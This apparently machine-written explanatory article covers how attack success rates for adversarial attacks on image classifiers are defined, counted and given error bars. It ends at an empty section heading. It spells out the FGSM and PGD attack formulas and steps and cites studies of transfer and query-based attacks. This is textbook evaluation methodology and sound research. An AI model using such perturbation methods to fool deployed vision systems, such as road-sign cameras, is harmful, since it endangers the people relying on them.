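# Why attack success rates vary across test inputs, and how to report them

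## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested inputs on which an adversarial attack makes a machine-learning model fail in the way the attacker intended. Researchers report it when they propose a new attack or want to show that a new defence stops known attacks. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Even with the same attack and model, an ASR can shift by tens of percentage points when the tester changes the images, viewing conditions, labels, number of tries or scoring rule.

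### Adversarial examples

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They then changed the photograph's colour values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, and a person could not see the difference. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of an ordinary input (the source image) that the model gets wrong.

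Random changes of the same size would have had almost no effect, and Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a sum. Suppose one unit in the network multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This increase grows with $n$ even when $\epsilon$ stays the same, and a colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values. Random changes raise some terms and lower others, so on average they cancel.

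A whole network is more complicated than one sum, but they argue that it behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. The attacker takes the gradient, which gives for each pixel value how fast the model's loss (its numerical error on the correct label $y$) grows as that value rises. One step along the signs of the gradient gives the altered image:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

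### Budget, goal and knowledge

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the permitted inputs as all valid images $z$ with $d(x, z) \le \epsilon$, so a budget is meaningful only for a specified distance $d$. The ℓ∞ distance limits the change to each pixel value separately, ℓ2 limits the straight-line distance between the two images, and ℓ1 limits the sum of the absolute changes. Common ℓ∞ budgets are 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

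The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the perturbation limit. One defended CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested labelled 47.97% of images correctly under attack at a limit of 4/255, but 9.92% at 8/255. Some researchers therefore fix the ASR and measure the distortion instead. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) report the smallest distortion that reaches an ASR of 90%.

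An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label that the attacker chose in advance. If the attacker wants a panda labelled as a gibbon, for example, "lemur" counts as a failure. Targeted attacks are harder, though perhaps not by much. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked the same pictures at several resolutions and found that forcing a chosen label took only modestly more distortion, and that the difference shrank as resolution rose. Croce and Hein use targeted attacks to cause any misclassification, aiming in turn at the nine wrong labels that the model scores highest. On one model, this cut accuracy under attack from 48.41% to 35.93%.

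Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then tries it on the target. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and adjusts them based on its outputs, which requires no gradient. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) classes both transfer and query-based attacks as black-box.

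Attackers who know less about a model usually have a lower ASR. A CIFAR-10 model trained for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks. One exception comes from *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), which simulated metal reflectors around vehicles to fool classifiers of radar images. The layouts optimised against one network, AConvNet, fooled it 69.1% of the time, but they fooled AlexNet, which was not used in the optimisation, 76.9% of the time.

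### Projected gradient descent

The most popular white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the single gradient step many times:

1. Start at the source image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every pixel value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result: pull any value that has strayed outside the budget, or outside the range of valid colours, back to the nearest permitted value.
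4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then check the label, and perhaps start again from another random point.

With $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. If it finds none for an image, either the image is safe or the search was too weak, and we can't tell which from the ASR alone. Each example it does find is real, so the measured ASR is a lower bound on the share of inputs for which some permitted change would fool the model.

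A measured attack success rate (ASR) can be far below what the strongest possible attack would achieve. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack and re-tested 49 defended models. In all but one case they got a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten points. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) shows the same problem within a single experiment. An attack on ViT-B/16, an image classifier, had an ASR of 63.50% under an ℓ1 budget. The measured ASR rose to 78.75% when a second rule prevented any pixel value from changing by more than 32/255. Every perturbation that satisfies both rules was already allowed under the first, so a perfect search could not have done better with the second rule added.

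Implementations of the same attack can also differ in strength. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored implementations by how close they came to the best result of any attack in their benchmark. On CIFAR-10, a self-tuning version of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

### Two ways to count

Take $N$ test inputs. Before any attack the model labels $C$ of them correctly, and these make up the clean-correct set. An untargeted attack then flips $S$ of those $C$ to a wrong label. Two summaries are in common use:

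$$\text{ASR} = \frac{S}{C} \qquad\qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{C - S}{N}$$

Since $C/N$ is the clean accuracy, robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR), an identity that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also give. It fails for targeted attacks, because an image given a wrong label other than the attacker's target counts as neither a successful attack nor a correct classification.

Dividing by $C$ leaves out images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound, vision and text, points out that counting those images would inflate the rate. But dividing by $C$ also has a side effect, which an example with ten images and two invented models shows. A dash marks an image that the model mislabels from the start, so the tester does not attack it.

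| Image | Model A, clean | Model A, attacked | Model B, clean | Model B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 6 | right | wrong | wrong | – |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | – |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong | – |
| 9 | wrong | – | wrong | – |
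| 10 | wrong | – | wrong | – |

Both models have a robust accuracy of 4/10, or 40%. Their ASRs are 4/8 = 50% for A and 1/5 = 20% for B, so a reader who saw only the ASRs would think B was more robust. On images 1 to 5, which both models label correctly, the attack succeeds exactly once against each model. The whole gap comes from images 6, 7 and 8. The attack succeeds against A on all three, but B's ASR excludes them because B mislabels them even without an attack.

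Shirian and colleagues gave the same 1,000 ImageNet images to two classifiers. ResNet-50 labelled 766 correctly and ViT-B/16 labelled 800 correctly, so at least 34 of the images used to calculate ViT-B/16's ASR were not used for ResNet-50's. A tester can use only the images both models label correctly, but that test set tends to contain a larger share of easy images.

The choice of denominator changes the ASR more for some models than for others. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, a survey by Bunzel (2026), has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its ASR is 19.6% on the clean-correct set, and 24.7% when all wrong answers are counted over all images. For an older ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested, with 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy, the two figures are 56.5% and 72.4%, respectively.

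Published papers use the name ASR for both conventions. Cinà and colleagues define ASR with the whole dataset in the denominator. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which studies models that recognise radio devices by their signals, does the same. Its formula for targeted attacks counts a success whenever the model assigns a signal to the target device. Some of these successes need no attack, unless the tester first removes the signals that really come from that device. Lemeire and colleagues divide by the clean-correct set within each class and then average the class rates, so a class with few images has as much weight as a class with many.

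When a paper reports only clean and attacked accuracy, a reader can estimate the ASR by dividing the drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy. This estimate is correct if the tester counted every initially wrong image as wrong throughout. If the tester instead perturbed and re-scored all the images, a few wrong answers will have turned right by chance, which makes the estimate too low. If this happens to image 9 for model A, correct answers fall from 8 to 5, and the estimate is 3/8 = 37.5% when the true ASR is 50%. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, checked this estimate on 36 models and 19 attacks and found it 3.09 points too low on average.

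### The choices behind a single rate

Even with the formula settled, whoever runs the test has made at least six decisions.

- Inputs: some source images have a much smaller margin than others, meaning that a smaller change is enough to flip the model's answer.
- Conditions: in a physical test, distance, angle, light and weather alter what the camera delivers to the model.
- Labels: a list that separates a hundred breeds of dog offers more ways to be wrong than a list with one entry for "dog".
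- Attempts: when Shirian and colleagues gave an attack five runs at each of 700 images instead of one, its ASR went from 88.71% to 92.43%, or 26 more images.
- Randomness of the attack: PGD with a random starting point can succeed on an image in one run and fail on the same image in the next.
- Judge: somebody or something has to decide whether an output counts as a failure, which takes real judgement when the output is a paragraph from a language model.

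Deciding whether an attack succeeded can be difficult with images too. An object detector draws boxes around several things at once, and *DETOUR* (2026), which deals with attacks that plant a hidden trigger in a detector, needs a separate success rule for each goal. If the goal is to make the detector label objects as a chosen class, one mislabelled box is enough. If the goal is to hide everything, the detector must miss every object, so an attack that hides four out of five pedestrians counts as a failure. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) uses a looser definition of success than usual for handwritten digits. It also counts cases where the classifier still labels the digit correctly but its two highest class probabilities are close together.

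### Three things that papers call variance

Many papers give a second figure after the rate, either in brackets or after a "±". Croce and Hein, for example, tested a defended CIFAR-10 model with a random component on 1,000 images in five runs, and reported its robust accuracy as 26.3 (0.85). At least three different statistics could be reported in those brackets.

One measure of spread is the standard deviation of the individual outcomes across inputs. Each image scores 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, so with an average of 0.263 the standard deviation is √(0.263 × 0.737), or about 44 percentage points. It measures how much the outcomes differ from image to image, and testing more images does not shrink it.

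Another is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. For independently drawn images, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images, here 44/√1000, or about 1.4 points. It estimates how far the 26.3 would typically fall from the average over all images of the same kind. Using four times as many images would halve the standard error.

The 0.85 is the standard deviation between the five runs, which used the same images but new random draws, as Croce and Hein state in their caption. Without that caption, a reader couldn't tell what the "±" meant, because the same result could correctly be reported as 26.3 ± 44, 26.3 ± 1.4 or 26.3 ± 0.85.

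For the model that kept 9.92% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, Croce and Hein give a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.03 points on the full 10,000-image test set. They used the same adversarial images in every run, so this figure reflects only the classifier's own randomness. The standard error over images is about 0.3 points, so a reader who mistook one for the other would misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of ten.

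"Run" is also ambiguous. Goodfellow and colleagues retrained a digit classifier with five random seeds and got an error rate on unaltered digits of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once, which is variation between models. The 3.09-point shortfall that Zimmerli and colleagues found has a standard deviation of 1.93 points across 684 pairings of a model with an attack.

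## How the variance divides between inputs and attempts

Imagine an attack that never misses: whenever the budget allows an adversarial example, the attack finds one. Its success on an image then depends only on the image's margin, the smallest change that makes the model's answer wrong. If the margin is at most the budget ε, the attack succeeds, and otherwise it fails. So for the clean-correct set,

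$$\text{ASR}(\epsilon) = \text{share of inputs with margin} \le \epsilon$$

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the equivalent result for a whole population of inputs, though only for a linear approximation of the model.

As the budget grows, the ASR rises fastest where many margins lie close together. When Croce and Hein raised the budget from 4/255 to 8/255, one model's accuracy under attack fell by 38 points, so about 38% of images had a measured margin between those two budgets. A slightly larger budget, or a new batch of images with slightly smaller margins, can change the ASR a lot when many margins lie near ε, but has little effect when few do.

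A margin is a distance between inputs, so it differs from the model's confidence. The gap between the model's two highest scores takes much less computation than the margin, but *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) proves that this gap can separate attackable from safe images at every budget only if ranking the images by gap and by margin gives the same order.

### Measured margins

Exact margins are hard to get. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks that look for the smallest successful change, and for each image kept the smallest change that any attack found. They tested 1,000 images on each of 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. Because the attacks can miss the smallest change, the distances they find can be larger than the true margin but never smaller.

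Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) computed lower bounds on the margin in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They used a verifier, a program that can prove no change up to a given size will alter the network's answer, and searched for the largest size it could prove safe. Their main experiment covered 12 small networks and 100 training and 100 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the setting that needed the fewest queries, each pair of network and training image took about three and a half hours of processor time on average. For larger CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier timed out too often to give reliable results.

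The measured margins differ a lot from image to image, and the shape of their distribution differs between networks. At a budget of 0.012, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perfect attack would have an ASR of 0% on one of Bosman and colleagues' networks and 7% on another. At 0.04, the rates are 51% and 34%, so which network looks more robust depends on the budget.

Scionis and colleagues found the same kind of reversal among defended models. When they ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Some of those moves need only small changes in score, though. At the usual ℓ2 budget, three of the models scored 70.3%, 70.9% and 71.1%, and with 1,000 images each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

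An image's margin also depends on the model. Bosman and colleagues ranked the same test images by margin on different networks and compared the rankings in pairs. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical, averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72, so an image that is hard to attack on one network may be fairly easy to attack on another.

### The two-part formula

A real attack may succeed on the same input in some runs and fail in others. For example, PGD with a random starting point may succeed on an image in seven runs out of ten. We therefore give each input $i$ a success probability $p_i$, the chance that one attempt on it succeeds. For a perfect attack, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, depending on the input's margin.

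Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from a large population, makes $k$ independent attempts on each, and averages all the results. Two things make this average vary from one test to the next:

1. Each attempt on input $i$ is like tossing a weighted coin, which has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging $k$ attempts divides that by $k$.
2. Another draw of inputs would have had other values of $p_i$. The variance of these values across the population is $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$, and repeating attempts on the same inputs does nothing to it.

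By the law of total variance, the variance of one input's score is the average of the first part plus the second. Averaging over $n$ inputs divides both by $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\text{ASR}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nk}$$

Here $E$ is the average over the population, and the standard error is the square root of the whole expression. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for tests of language models, with questions in place of images and repeated answers in place of attempts.

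If half the inputs in a population have $p = 0.9$ and half have $p = 0.1$, the average is 0.5. Every $p_i$ is 0.4 away from the average, so $\mathrm{Var}(p_i) = 0.16$, and $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.09 for every input. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

| Inputs | Attempts per input | Total attempts | Standard error, all inputs of this kind | Standard error, these inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
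| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.95 |

Making 900 more attempts on the same 100 inputs, for a total of ten per input, reduces the standard error only from 5.0 points to 4.1. Even unlimited attempts on those inputs would leave it at 4.0. Using the 900 attempts on 900 new inputs instead reduces it to 1.6. Whenever the $p_i$ differ, one attempt on each of many inputs gives the smallest standard error for a fixed total number of attempts. Repeats make sense when new inputs are hard to produce, such as printed objects that somebody has to make and photograph.

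The last column is for a tester who only cares about the inputs in the test. For example, a company might want to know how often stickers fool a car's camera on road signs in general, or only on the 100 signs along one shuttle route. These are different estimands, which are the exact quantities a tester wants to know. If the company only cares about the shuttle route and tests all 100 signs, the choice of signs adds no variance, so the first term of the formula disappears.

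The choice of estimand can make the error bar several times wider or narrower, and testers don't always choose the right one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that measuring only the noise between repeated answers is enough when only a specific set of questions matters, but that most tests are meant to measure an ability beyond their own questions. Wang faults Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks with fewer than 100 questions, for confidence intervals that leave out the variation between questions.

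Both terms describe random variation, but some of the tester's decisions have effects that don't average out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the random parts of a test, such as the item, the wording of the prompt and the repetition, from fixed choices such as the scoring method. A lenient judge is lenient on every attempt, so more attempts make the estimate more precise without correcting for the leniency. Messing recommends reporting the estimate together with how it changes under other fixed choices.

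### Unequal inputs, same error bar

One might expect a population of very easy and very hard inputs to need a wider error bar than a uniform one. With one attempt per independently drawn input, it doesn't. Write μ for the average of the $p_i$ and set $k = 1$. The two parts then add up to

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + E[p_i(1-p_i)] = \left(E[p_i^2] - \mu^2\right) + \left(\mu - E[p_i^2]\right) = \mu(1-\mu)$$

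The $E[p_i^2]$ terms cancel, so the total variance does not depend on how much success rates differ between inputs. A single attempt on a randomly drawn input succeeds with probability μ, and its result is either 0 or 1, so its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$.

Below are four populations with the same average rate of 50%, each tested with 100 inputs. The figures are again standard errors in points.

| Population | All inputs of this kind, 1 attempt | All inputs of this kind, 10 attempts | These inputs only, 1 attempt |
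|---|---|---|---|
| Every $p$ is 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| $p$ spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Half 1, half 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The second row is Miller's worked example, in which the variance between inputs is 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6. A second attempt on each input removes a third of the total variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds. In the last row, repeated attempts don't reduce the variance because every attempt on an input gives the same result.

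A tester therefore can't make an ASR more precise by making the attack less random. If PGD always starts from the same point, each image's result becomes a fixed success or failure, and the spread between runs drops to zero. But the variance of the ASR as an estimate for other images is still μ(1−μ)/n, and all of it is now in the first term.

Miller warns about the equivalent step for language models, lowering the temperature, which is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero turns the evenly spread population in the table into the half 1, half 0 population. This triples the variance that repeating the questions can't reduce.

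Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from repeated answers, and at 0.2 most came from the questions, while the total stayed about the same. The steady total is an empirical finding, because Wang measured differences between pairs of models, and the algebra above doesn't guarantee a constant total for those differences.

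The cancellation depends on drawing the inputs independently and trying each one once. Differences in success rate between inputs matter again if the tester repeats attempts, collects inputs in groups, looks at subgroups, or applies the result to a different mix of inputs.

### Clusters and the design effect

Many test sets consist of clusters of related inputs, such as the frames of one video. If an attack hides a parked car in one frame, it will probably hide the car in the next frame too, so the second frame adds little information.

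Let $r$ be the correlation between the results of two frames from the same scene, and let each scene have $m$ frames. The average over a scene then contains $m$ variances, one per frame, and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each $r$ times as large as a variance. Compared with $m$ independent frames, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r$$

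Dividing the number of inputs by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent inputs that would be equally informative. For 20 scenes of 50 frames with $r = 0.5$, the design effect is 25.5, so the 1,000 images are as informative as about 39 independent ones. If the ASR is near 50%, the standard error is 8.0 points, whereas treating the frames as independent would give 1.6.

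Filming for longer would hardly help. Five frames from each of the 20 scenes give 100 images with an effective sample size of 33, and adding more frames per scene cannot raise it above 40. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that the effective sample size is close to the number of individuals when cluster membership makes no difference, and close to the number of clusters when the members of each cluster are nearly alike.

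The 0.5 in this example is an assumption, and real correlations vary widely. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most correlations found in practice are between 0 and 0.20. Miller's figures for MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, imply a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large.

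Even a small correlation matters when clusters are big. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the design effect to groups of test prompts for language models. With $r = 0.1$, it is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates 95% confidence intervals for 400 texts with the same correlation and a rate of 90%. The interval extends 4.3 percentage points on either side of the estimate if each person wrote 10 of the texts, and 9.3 if each wrote 50.

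The correlation has to be calculated from the successes and failures at the budget being reported. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that when a result depends on whether a score passes a cutoff, the correlation between the scores cannot replace the correlation between the pass-or-fail results, and the effective sample size can change with the cutoff. For attacks, the margin is the score and the budget is the cutoff. Two frames with similar margins may still get different results if the budget lies between those margins, so a value of $r$ measured at 4/255 may be wrong at 8/255.

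Testers rarely know $r$ well before they start. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) therefore advises treating the number of clusters as the main measure of sample size. In its example, 600 rows in clusters of 20 with a correlation of 0.60 carry about as much information as 48 independent rows. Counting the 30 clusters instead gives a more cautious figure.

Repeated attempts on one input are a cluster too. Their correlation is $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)/[\mu(1-\mu)]$, which is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 in the example where $p_i$ is 0.9 or 0.1. With ten attempts per input, the design effect is 6.76, so the 1,000 attempts on 100 inputs give about as much precision as 148 attempts on separate inputs. The standard error is 4.1 percentage points, the same as from the two-part formula.

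### Changing the mix

An overall ASR is a weighted average of the rates in its subgroups. If a share $w_g$ of the tested inputs belongs to subgroup $g$, then

$$\text{ASR} = \sum_g w_g \, \text{ASR}_g$$

The overall rate can therefore change even when no subgroup's rate does. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a targeted transfer attack on classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. On a ResNet classifier, the attack succeeded in 95.3% of tries when the target label was "bicycle", 87.0% for "tiger", 82.4% for "motorcycle", 65.3% for "cup" and 14.6% for "road".

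With equal numbers of tries for the five targets, the ASR is 68.9%. Without "road" it would be 82.5%, and if half of all tries aimed at "road" and the rest were split evenly, it would be 48.6%. The standard error doesn't capture this dependence on the mix of targets, because it measures how much the ASR would vary between samples with the same mix.

The overall ASR shifts more when the subgroups' rates differ more. Against ViT, another classifier in the same experiment, the five rates all lie between 90.2% and 97.9%. Giving "road" half the tries would lower ViT's overall ASR by 0.6 points, compared with 20 for ResNet. A change of mix can also reverse the order of two models. With equal numbers of tries per subgroup, ResNet looks easier to attack than the network ShuffleNet, at 68.9% against 66.8%. With half the tries aimed at "road", ShuffleNet looks easier to attack, at 49.7% against 48.6%.

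A tester who can recognise the subgroups in advance can also get a more precise result by sampling each one separately. In the population with 0.9 and 0.1, suppose the tester knows that the two kinds of input are equally common. Drawing exactly 50 of each, and trying each input once, cuts the standard error from 5.0 points to 3.0, because chance no longer decides how many hard inputs end up in the test. The tester also learns that the attack succeeds about 90% of the time on one kind of input and 10% on the other, which the overall rate of 50% does not show.

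### Measuring the spread

These formulas don't give the actual spread of the $p_i$. One attempt per input can't reveal it either, since all four populations in the earlier table would produce about 50 successes in 100 attempts. Two attempts per input are enough for a rough estimate. The two results disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so half the share of inputs on which they disagree estimates $E[p_i(1-p_i)]$. Disagreement on 18% of inputs would give the 0.09 used in the example. Subtracting this value from $\mu(1-\mu)$ gives an estimate of $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$.

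Keeping the results for each input lets the tester estimate the noise between attempts more precisely. The tester could instead run the whole test a few times and take the standard deviation of the overall scores, but this wastes most of the data. Wang compared the two methods in a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, and the estimate from whole-run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

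The measured spreads are often large. Wang found that language models' success rates on individual questions fit a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with parameters μ and 1−μ. This distribution is highest at the two ends, so models get many questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Half of the variance comes from differences between questions, and half from differences between repeated answers to the same question. Wang's data come from tests of correctness, not attacks.

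In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) also fitted Beta distributions to the results of repeated attacks on language models. The fitted distributions are often concentrated near zero, meaning that many requests have almost no chance of success on any one attempt. The researchers use these distributions to predict ASR@K, the share of inputs on which at least one of K attempts succeeds.

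A spread measured in one test may not carry over to another. Feng and colleagues caution that their fitted values describe the chosen requests, attack, model and judge together, and may change if the requests do. For images, margins correlate only weakly between networks, so a spread measured on one network may not hold for another. To avoid some of this measuring, *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) calculates a difficulty score for attacks that make people vanish from an object detector's output, using the detector's response to the unaltered image. The score is meant to predict how much optimisation the attack will need, not $p_i$, so a tester who wants the split between inputs and attempts still has to run the attack more than once.

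## Experiments that change only the images

Few researchers attack all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, because it takes too much computing. Most draw a sample, typically of 1,000 images that the models classify correctly, and treat them all as equally suitable. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) by keeping the models and attacks the same and changing only the images.

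### 19,025 images and 42 pairs of models

They used seven classifiers: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-B and the larger ViT-L. All are now old models. Only the 19,025 images that all seven labelled correctly entered the experiment, 38% of the validation set. Each image then went through the same procedure:

1. Take one of the seven models as the source and pick a wrong label at random.
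2. Run 50 rounds of PGD towards that label, with an ℓ∞ budget of 38/255. If the attack fails on the source model, try again with another label, up to five times.
3. After every round, show the current image to the other six models, and count a transfer for each one that now gives any wrong answer.

Each of the seven source models is paired with six target models, which makes 42 pairs, so an image's transfer count can range from 0 to 42. The procedure was repeated with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small ℓ2 change to the image that gives a wrong label the highest score by a set margin.

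The test conditions favor the attacker. The perturbation budget is almost ten times the 4/255 commonly used on ImageNet, and the attacker can check the target after each round, which an attacker without access to it could not do. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing images with each other than for comparing results across papers.

In the June 2021 version of the paper, about 3,445 images (18%) never transferred and about 1,213 (6%) transferred more than 25 times. A later version added a third attack, MI-FGSM, which is like PGD but carries momentum over from earlier rounds. MI-FGSM produced 535,775 transfers out of a possible 799,050, compared with 173,542 for PGD and 115,688 for Carlini-Wagner. When Ozbulak and colleagues averaged each image's transfers over the three attacks, only 585 images had fewer than five. An image that never transfers under the first two attacks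 needs at least 15 transfers under MI-FGSM to average five, so most of the 3,445 had probably resisted only because the first two attacks transferred poorly.

They also tried ordinary noise within the same budget: random changes to each pixel value, Gaussian noise, and making the whole picture lighter or darker. The noise changed at least one model's label for 9,615 images, about half. Each image had many chances to be relabelled, since there were seven models, up to ten tries with Gaussian noise, and every brightness shift from −38 to 38. Even so, part of the transfer rate at this budget comes from images whose labels change without any optimised attack.

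### The 12.5-point range

To measure how much the choice of images could change a result, they drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, computed the transfer rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. For adversarial examples made on ViT-B and tested on ViT-L, the rate ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%. They concluded that even random sampling can produce conflicting results.

Sampling error predicts a range of about this size. At a rate near 45%, the standard error for 1,000 images is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 1000), or 1.57 points. Because each sample contains about a twentieth of the pool, this falls to 1.53. The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.85 standard errors above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below, so the expected range is 2 × 3.85 × 1.53 = 11.8 points.

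The gap between the highest and lowest result grows with the number of samples, even though each sample is as precise as before:

| Samples of 1,000 images | Expected gap between highest and lowest rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 7.7 points |
| 1,000 | 9.9 points |
| 10,000 | 11.8 points |

A research group normally draws one sample, and 95% of the time its attack success rate will be within 3 points of the rate for the whole pool. Two groups that draw their samples independently will usually get rates within about 4.3 points of each other. The chance that their rates differ by 12.5 points or more is roughly one in a hundred million.

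Other figures in the paper's supplement fit this explanation less well. With the Carlini-Wagner attack from ViT-L to AlexNet, the average rate is 12.5%, which implies a standard error of 1.0 points and a range of about 8 points. The reported rates run from 6.1% to 18.2%, a range of 12.1 points. A random sample would almost never give a rate six standard errors below the average, so either the sampling differed from the paper's description or the table contains an error.

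### One image per class

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 59 black-box attacks in *BlackboxBench* and checked whether the results depended on the images. They drew five subsets of ImageNet, each containing 1,000 images, one per class. The average results barely changed between subsets and the attacks kept their ranking, which seems at first to contradict the previous result. But they found large differences when they compared five images from the same class.

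The two papers' results are consistent once we account for the number of samples. Five samples of 1,000 images should differ by at most 3.6 points on average, even if single images differ as much as possible. Zheng and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that averaging over 1,000 classes divides the variance by about 1,000, so the standard deviation of the overall ASR can't exceed about 1.6 points.

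Taking one image per class is also a way of sampling each subgroup separately, so it removes some of the variance that a purely random sample has. Let $p_c$ be the attack's success rate on images of class $c$. An image drawn from that class gives a result with variance $p_c(1-p_c)$, and averaging over $n$ classes gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\text{ASR}}) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{n}$$

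where μ is the average of the class rates. A purely random sample has the same formula without the subtraction. Suppose the attack succeeds on 30% of images in half the classes and 70% in the other half. Then $\mathrm{Var}(p_c)$ is 0.04, and the standard error for 1,000 images falls from 1.58 points to 1.45. The saving is small because most of the variance in this example lies within classes. A tester with only one image per class can't measure the saving either, but the usual formula errs on the safe side by giving a slightly wide error bar.

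The two designs may also estimate different averages. Choosing one image per class gives every class the same weight, while drawing at random from the 19,025 images gives more weight to classes that all seven models recognise well.

Query counts are less stable than success rates because a few hard images can dominate the average. When an attack may use up to 10,000 queries per image, the same footnote's formula allows a standard deviation of up to 158 queries for the average over 1,000 images. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports that Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, averaged 204 or 221 queries overall, depending on the model. On the hardest 5% of images for the Inception-v3 classifier, it averaged 2,779 queries. If the overall average for Inception-v3 was also near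 200, those images accounted for more than half of all the queries.

### What makes an image easy

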